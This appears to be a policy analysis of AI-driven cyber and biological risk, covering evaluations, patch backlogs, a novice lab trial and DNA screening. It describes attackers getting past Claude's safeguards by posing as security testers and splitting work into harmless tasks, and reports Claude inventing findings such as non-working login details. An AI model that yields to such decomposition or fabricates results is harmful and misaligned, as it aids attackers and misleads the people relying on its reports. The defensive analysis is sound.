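Adaptation buffer = forecast lead + diffusion lag

The forecast lead is the time between when people can clearly foresee the capability and when the first model has it. The diffusion lag is the time between that first model and wide availability. Defences can be ready in time only if the buffer is longer than the time it takes to put them in place.

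Suppose experts foresee a capability 12 months before the first model has it, and an open-weight model matches that model 5 months later. The buffer is 17 months. If defending every hospital takes 24 months, the defenders will be 7 months short. Working at a steady pace, they will have protected about 71% of hospitals when the capability becomes widely available if they start as soon as the forecast is clear, but only 21% if they wait until the first model appears.

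The forecast lead can be negative, meaning that the developer notices a capability only after the first model with it appears. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss some dangerous capabilities until a model is widely available. If the developer in the example noticed the capability two months after the first model appeared, the buffer would shrink to three months. Measuring uplift before release can therefore give defenders more time, even if no developer withholds its model.

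Defenders can also use frontier models. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and according to Fasano and colleagues, they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before similar models reached attackers. Repairing flaws takes time, however, and even published repairs can help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates.

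Better models don't always give defenders an advantage. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that defenders with a better protein-prediction program might still struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Leading developers also lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling, because everyone else can then catch up.

Toner admits that her strategy could fail if progress is so fast that several new threats arrive together, or if the companies that run critical infrastructure can't change quickly enough. A buffer of a few months would suit defences that need only a software update, but new vaccine factories would take much longer to build, so most of the lead time for them has to come from forecasting.

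### What shortens the buffer

Anyone who steals the first model's parameters could use the capability at once, before an open-weight release makes it widely available and perhaps without the developer knowing. Pilz and colleagues think competitors, governments or major terrorist groups might attempt such a theft. If one succeeded, defenders who had planned around the average lag would be unprepared for one of the most capable attackers.

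Removing safeguards can have a similar effect. If anyone can get a closed model's help by phrasing a request cleverly, its capability is already available to the public. The attacker who broke into the European telecommunications company used a long prompt to get past a model's safeguards. Open-weight models are a more lasting problem because users can alter them and, as AISI notes, the developer can no longer monitor use or ban users. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of an unaltered GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

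Developers may also find new ways to improve a model whose parameters are already public. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all its gains to further training. Kumari reports that GLM-5.2 failed all 100 tasks on an Anthropic test of writing exploits, while GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of them. A defender who tested GLM-5.2 in June and concluded that open-weight models could not write such exploits would have been wrong by August.

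Most attackers could not repeat Z.ai's work, which took expertise and a lot of computing power. But they only need someone else to do it and publish the result. An evaluation of an open-weight model therefore sets a lower limit on what people will later be able to do with it.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying a release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it completed safety tests, which added little to a lag of several months. Toner favours such limited delays and is glad that the most advanced models usually stay closed at first.

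### Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI

People also use "diffusion" for something much slower, the adoption of a technology across the economy. The economist Paul David found that American factories took about four decades after the first power stations to gain the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Hospitals and water companies may also take a long time to adopt AI, because they have to buy it, train staff, connect it to old equipment and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

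An attacker can start using a dangerous capability without waiting for any of this. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Slow adoption by hospitals is therefore poor evidence that attackers will be slow too.

Attackers can also accept much less reliable tools. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. No hospital would use a system that got patients' records right one time in ten, but an attacker with that success rate would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If each attempt cost $46, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 on this test, the average cost of a success would be $460. Against a real network, failed attempts might alert the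 defenders and make later attempts harder.

Some attackers lack the skill to run a large model or see no reason to change methods that already work, so a public release does not give every criminal frontier capabilities. But the equipment they need keeps getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips were matching frontier performance within a year or less. Catastrophic risk may depend more on how quickly the fastest few attackers adopt new capabilities than on the average.

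Slow adoption of AI can both reduce and increase fragility. A hospital that has not yet given AI an important role cannot be disrupted by its failure. But if the hospital also puts off using AI to find flaws in its own network, attackers may find them first. Defenders get open-weight models at the same time as attackers, and the software company Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach in 2026. A hospital with old equipment and few security staff would probably need much longer to do the same.

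## What do AI-enabled cyberattacks show?

During 2026, AI models became much better at breaking into computer networks, while most of the networks people rely on changed little. This makes the year a natural experiment, though a rough one, because defenders got new models too and attackers take time to adopt them. Attacks should have become far more damaging if capability alone determined the harm, but better models should have made little difference if only weak systems mattered.

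### A fixed target and better models

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network allows the cleanest comparison because the target stayed the same while the models changed. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

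Ten attempts are too few to show much. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still do at least this well about 18% of the time. A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of improvement. It focuses on the equipment that controls industrial machinery. The April version could not complete it, but the newer version did in 3 of 10 attempts.

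Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview soon lost their head start. Within weeks, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs. AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. They completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, only six of which would take an expert eight hours or more, so the tests were too easy to measure how far ahead of the trend the models were.

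The 32-step network was also an easy target, with no active defenders. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already given it access to.

### A harder target

AISI then spent five months building a network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with separate systems for offices, network management and research. Administrators had their own protected workstation, and software on the computers checked for malicious activity. The attacking model had to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research systems. It had to find its own route through the network because AISI had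 not planted one.

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had succeeded in every completed run of a cybersecurity test that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the fastest run.

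Help Net Security lists several reasons why a real attack might be harder. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had no security staff to respond to alarms, and a Windows password protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in setting up the router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models could do better with larger budgets or a human guiding them.

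The most important omission is probably a security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model averaged 100% on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of avoiding detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. If those tests are a good guide, the risk has grown less for organisations that watch their networks closely than for those that rely on keeping intruders out.

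Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's Critical rating for the model, since both ways to qualify for that rating involve hardened systems. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened".

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also cautions that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

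### Finding flaws is no longer the slow part

To make a software flaw useless to attackers, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real and tell the program's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and every organisation that uses the program has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 with about 50 partners. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws after a month, and several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

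Anthropic publishes counts of reports and patches for the open-source work. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,376 |
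| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

Reports can outnumber confirmed flaws because Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without outside review. By November it had sent 3,225 this way. That still left at least 28,000 possible flaws that nobody had reviewed or reported.

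Anthropic says that human review is the slowest step, but flaws that pass review must then wait for maintainers to patch them. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Since May, Anthropic had reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers had patched about 3 a day. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

Patching did not speed up during that time. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in about late August, which works out to 3.4 patches a day before then and 3.1 a day afterwards. At this rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already reported to them. Faster review would only lengthen their queue unless they also got more help.

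Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

The queue may look more dangerous than it is. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Garrity also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws when its dashboard gave 421. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they could not check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

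Organisations that control their own code can patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reports that business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. The comparison is loose, because the figure pools many companies and their flaws may have been easier to fix. Anthropic plausibly attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code, while an open-source flaw usually has to wait for a volunteer.

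#### Did the number of flaws found rise by over 1000%?

The *Singapore Consensus*, a report on research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), states that new AI models have raised the number of flaws found in "some critical software" by over 1000%. Its executive summary doesn't name the software or give a source.

The claim fits the figures for the Firefox browser and may come from them. In March 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in two weeks. Anthropic later reported that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview, a rise of about 1,130%.

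The figure would be badly wrong for software in general. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the number of publicly recorded flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. Finding more flaws doesn't mean that software has become less secure. Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws in Firefox, so attackers can't use them against anyone who has installed the update.

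### From a patch to a protected computer

Attackers can learn from a patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes, so organisations need to install it before attackers do so. Organisations were slow to install patches even before the recent models. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to use. Haigh now recommends dealing with flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

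Attackers are getting faster. Garrity looked at 495 flaws that had their first evidence of use in attacks in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23% of the flaws, the evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier, so even an organisation that installed every patch immediately could have been too late.

That 23% was down from 29% in 2025, but VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6% for 2024, so there is no clear trend. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose much more. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier periods.

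Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI and could confirm that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for all flaws. He concludes that the effect of AI on attacks has been "real but modest", and that companies have overhyped it.

His data are the best available check on predictions of disaster, but they end in June, before GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight GLM-5.3 were released. Evidence of an attack often appears months after it happens. He also counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that lets attackers into 10,000 networks counts the same as one that lets them into a single network.

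Other counts show faster growth. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly published serious flaws used in attacks rose from 71 to 146 in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. A later Rapid7 report gives a rise of up to 40% for the second quarter of 2026. Rapid7 and VulnCheck both sell protection against such attacks, though Garrity's conclusion would not give customers a reason to buy more.

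### An espionage campaign and what limited it

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only a few times per attempt. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security testers and breaking the work into harmless-looking tasks.

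The attackers got into only a small number of the organisations they targeted, partly because the model was unreliable. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work. Anthropic's monitoring also limited the campaign by eventually detecting it, and the company banned the accounts. The targets' own defences may also have stopped some of the attacks.

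Claude's mistakes and Anthropic's monitoring are unlikely to protect targets for long. A model could not complete Zero Energy with made-up results, because it had to recover a real password hash. Anthropic could not have monitored the attackers if they had used an open-weight model, and the best open-weight models are only months behind in hacking ability.

By autumn 2026 attackers were disrupting governments with AI tools. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes attacks on the European Commission, Britain's welfare and pensions department and the Canadian government. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that attackers used the freely available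 ARTEX framework against the Commission. Canada found a breach in its export permit system on 25 November and restored it three days later.

Canada's government said that many of the flaws and techniques were well known, and that AI was helping attackers find and use them faster. Based on what the governments have disclosed, none of these attacks caused as much disruption as NotPetya.

### Why the balance between attack and defence can shift

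The offence-defence balance is how easily attackers can succeed compared with how easily defenders can stop them. A tool that helps both sides can still change this balance. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models invasions and cyberattacks in which both sides increase their investment. In these models, the increase favours attackers if both sides have invested little so far, and defenders if both have already invested a lot.

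A simplified example shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use any flaw they have found that defenders have not fixed. The last column assumes that defenders fix only 12% of the flaws they find, the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by November.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 12% of what they find |
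|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |

If defenders fix everything they find, better search tools help attackers at first, because each side mostly finds flaws that the other has missed. Eventually defenders find nearly every flaw, leaving attackers few to use. If defenders fix only 12% of what they find, better tools keep helping attackers. In this example, further searching by both sides eventually helps defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find.

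The assumption that the two sides search independently may be too pessimistic. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI models will probably find many of the same flaws, so each fix is more likely to close a flaw that attackers know about. But the table may also make defence look too easy, since an attacker may need only one of the nine remaining flaws.

### The argument from earlier bug-finding tools

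Security researchers had powerful automated tools long before Mythos Preview. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that such tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and are free to download. Attackers could use these tools too, but the tools came to be used mainly for defense. Defenders funded much of their development and could use them more effectively because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

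Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should require extraordinary government action if society absorbed those tools without it. They admit that earlier changes were painful. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had a large advantage for a while, and teenagers could take down major websites.

The Firefox results support their argument, since Mozilla used a new model to find flaws and fixed them itself. But a fuzzer only finds inputs that make a program misbehave. An attacker still has to work out how to exploit the flaw, break into a network and move through it. The AISI tests show that recent models can do this work too, so they can replace more of an attacker's skilled labour than a fuzzer could.

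The earlier tools also helped most where a software company could fix its own product and send the update to its users. A hospital can't rewrite the software in a scanner, and may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve a patch. A water company may be able to update its control equipment only during a planned shutdown. Haigh advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. That is sensible for a forgotten web server, but a hospital may have no replacement for its old system.

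Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They say hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that Project Glasswing and similar programmes are not enough. They propose paying for security testing and help at such places. So the history of fuzzers is a good reason to expect well-funded software companies to cope, but it does not show that the organisations using their software will cope as quickly.

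### Which source of risk does the evidence favour?

Improved AI capabilities explain the rise in cyber risk in 2026 better than fragile systems do. In the AISI tests, later models succeeded against targets where earlier ones had failed, even though nobody had weakened the targets. So far, the rise is much clearer in attackers' capabilities than in actual attacks.

It is harder to tell whether removing the AI or the weaknesses would lower the risk more, because the attacks on Canada, like the telecommunications intrusion, combined AI with known flaws. Zero Energy provides some of the first evidence about what happens when a very capable model attacks a fairly strong system, and it suggests that closing the known routes of attack is no longer enough. A network with the same protections and a good security team might have withstood the attack, so tests with active defenders would be very useful.

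None of these tests or attacks shows how likely a catastrophe is. To cause one, an attacker who can take over one company's network would still have to do lasting damage to essential services in many places, or set off failures that spread by themselves.

Which source of risk people can reduce soonest depends on the target. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview immediately, but GPT-5.5 nearly matched it within weeks, and by August GLM-5.3 was about as good on one test of writing exploits. A delay of four months was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws. Open-source maintainers patched 421 flaws in about the same time, but many hospitals would still have been waiting for the updates.

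## What does biological risk show?

Researchers can let an AI model attack a copy of a company network, but nobody can safely test whether it would help someone start an epidemic. The evidence on biological risk therefore covers separate parts of the process. An attacker would need knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and a way to release a pathogen, which would then have to spread faster than public health services could contain it.

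| Stage | How AI might help an attacker | What depends on the surrounding system |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explaining and combining published research | Little, because much of the research is already public |
| Materials | Planning, though a language model can't supply physical goods | Whether suppliers check orders and customers |
| Laboratory skill | Advice when experiments fail | Who can use laboratories and equipment |
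| Release | Planning | Policing and intelligence |
| Spread | Possibly, by helping to design a more transmissible pathogen | Immunity, ventilation and how people behave |
| Public health response | Little directly | Early detection, hospitals, vaccines and public trust |

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the right knowledge, a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 20% chance of managing a release. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 1 in 2,000 chance of completing all four stages. An AI adviser that guaranteed the right knowledge and tripled the chance of success in the laboratory would raise this to about 1 in 333. If suppliers then cut the chance of getting the materials to 2%, the overall chance would fall to about 1 in 1,670.

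Perfect knowledge only doubles the attacker's chances of success here, because half of attackers would have found that knowledge anyway. Help in the laboratory could matter much more, so researchers have tried to measure its effect.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks did not involve a dangerous pathogen. Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The judges did not know who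 had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

Nine successes are too few to show that AI did not help. Three more in the AI group would have turned its slight disadvantage into a 38% advantage. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that with so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

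After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect, but the model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The trial gives no sign that small gains on individual tasks multiply across the sequence. If three tasks were independent, a 1.4-fold gain on each would produce a combined gain of about 2.7-fold, but the same model's estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.3-fold, with a similarly wide interval.

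The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, claims "some confidence" that there was no such effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. According to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result.

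However, the trial covers only one kind of attacker. METR points out that a trial of whether AI helps teams of experts create something new would be much harder to run. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and did not ask them to combine the tasks into a single project, so real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out. But a determined attacker could practise for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

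### Why do AI models score so much better on tests?

AI models have outscored human experts on written tests. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives later scores on the same kind of test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts averaged 22%, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%.

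The gap between 28% and about 60% suggests that novices miss much of the information a model could provide. They may ask the wrong questions or fail to recognise a wrong answer. AI still helps novices considerably with computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

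Many biologists attribute the rest of the gap to tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing experiments. Participants in the laboratory trial did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show technique better than text.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another cause, which was that the models had often given wrong advice. At one stage of the work, the original analysis had counted 56 AI users as having chosen the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had worked from a plan that could have succeeded. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% among all 56. Those 29 may have been more able to begin with, so better advice might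 not have helped the others as much.

This matters because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can teach someone to use their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial partly supports both sides. Five people completed the core tasks with no AI and no teacher, but more than 90% of each group failed, even at simplified tasks.

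A laboratory trial with 2026 models would help to settle this, but nobody seems to have published results from one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3. Beam gave less help, as judged by a scoring guide. But nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and comparing two AI models does not show how much either helps beyond an internet search. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

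Trials also lag behind new models. METR notes that developers released four new leading models while the 2025 trial was running. It recommends running a trial about every six months, and reports that the first cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known written test did. The main shortage is of people who can run such trials. OpenAI is trying to make written tests more realistic. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because questions built from published charts may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

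### What the developers decided

AI companies acted without waiting for laboratory evidence. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same rating in February 2026.

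Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns giving people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

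These are the developers' own judgements, and outsiders can't fully check them. A company has a commercial reason to place a model below a threshold that would delay its release, but it may also gain from rating a model as dangerous, because that can make the model sound impressive. Treating a model as High because nobody could rule it out is a precaution, and is compatible with the weak result of the laboratory trial.

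### Checking orders for DNA

Most attackers would still need physical materials, which gives defenders a place to intervene regardless of what AI models can do. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

Screening was long voluntary in the United States. The Biden administration's 2024 framework made it a condition of federal research funding. A May 2025 executive order then told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government web page. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences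 may buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening. Screening was easy for them to support because most of the cost would fall on DNA companies, not AI developers.

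A national law would still leave gaps. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers and recommends adding screening to the agenda of US–China talks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers.

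In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) define success by 2030 for their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. That would be weak protection if an attacker could keep trying at no risk, but much stronger if each caught order were reported to the police, because the attacker would probably have to succeed the first time.

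Screening software also has flaws. A 2025 Microsoft-led study in *Science* by Wittmann and colleagues found that widely used programs could miss some hazardous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The researchers worked only on computers and told the software's makers before publishing. After repairs, the programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to remain harmful. Within months, defenders had mostly restored the protection that AI had weakened, because they only had to update some software.

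### Did preparedness help against COVID-19?

If screening fails and a disease begins to spread, the outcome depends on the public health response. COVID-19 tested that response worldwide, and researchers still disagree about the results.

The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries in preparedness for epidemics. The World Health Organization later estimated that the country had more than 900,000 more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than would have been expected without the pandemic. New Zealand, which ranked well below the United States, had fewer deaths than expected. But New Zealand is a group of remote islands that closed its border early, so comparing the two countries can't show how much preparation matters.

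A 2022 study in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, compared 177 countries. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. But countries where people trusted each other and their government had fewer infections. If this link is causal, the world might have had 40% fewer infections had trust between people been at least as high everywhere as in Denmark. The study could not establish causation, and trusting countries differ from others in many ways.

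Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, reached a more favourable conclusion about preparedness. They used excess deaths, which are less affected by poor record-keeping than official COVID-19 deaths, and adjusted for the age of each population. After these changes, countries with higher scores had fewer deaths, although the United States remained an exception. Some of these researchers had worked on the index, but their adjustments are reasonable, because older people were far more likely to die and many poor countries have young populations.

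Laboratories, plans and stockpiles probably reduce deaths, but they help little if leaders don't use them or people don't follow advice. Fragile systems may therefore be slow to fix, because a government can buy masks in a few months but may need many years to win people's trust.

### Why people are harder to protect than software

Public health services also take much longer to protect people than software companies take to protect computers.

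| | Software flaws | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a fix | About two weeks for serious open-source flaws that maintainers did patch | 326 days from the published genome to the first UK authorisation of a vaccine |
| Time to protect half of those at risk | About 55 days after a patch, for flaws attackers were known to use | Over a year after vaccinations began, when about 45% of the world's people had received two doses |
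| Damage nobody can reverse | Stolen or lost data, and any harm to people who relied on the system | Deaths and lasting illness |

Companies developed the COVID-19 vaccines far faster than the previous record of about four years, for mumps. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and almost all the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing. AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore save little time unless companies and regulators also sped up testing and manufacturing, much as finding software flaws faster has left maintainers with a backlog of flaws to fix.

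Delay is dangerous because infections multiply. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and the total doubles every week. After 100 days, about 2 million people will have caught the disease. If the total doubles every two weeks instead, about 14,000 will have caught it. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even a vaccine developed that quickly would come too late for many people unless other measures slowed the spread first.

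An attacker may also need only one success. The branching model of cascading failures applies to epidemics, where each infected person infects *m* others on average. If *m* is 2 and the number of further infections follows a Poisson distribution, a single case has an 80% chance of starting an outbreak that keeps growing until people change their behaviour or become immune. If *m* is 1.2, the chance is 31% from one case and 98% from ten. Real diseases often spread less evenly, with a few people causing most infections, so more outbreaks die out than these figures suggest.

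### Two arguments from the same facts

Slow repair strengthens the case for restricting dangerous biological capabilities. A new pandemic may meet two of Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for restriction: great potential harm and weak later defences. If an AI model becomes available a year too early and enables a break-in at a company, the company can often recover, but deaths in a pandemic are permanent. Even a short delay is therefore more valuable in biology, if governments use it to prepare.

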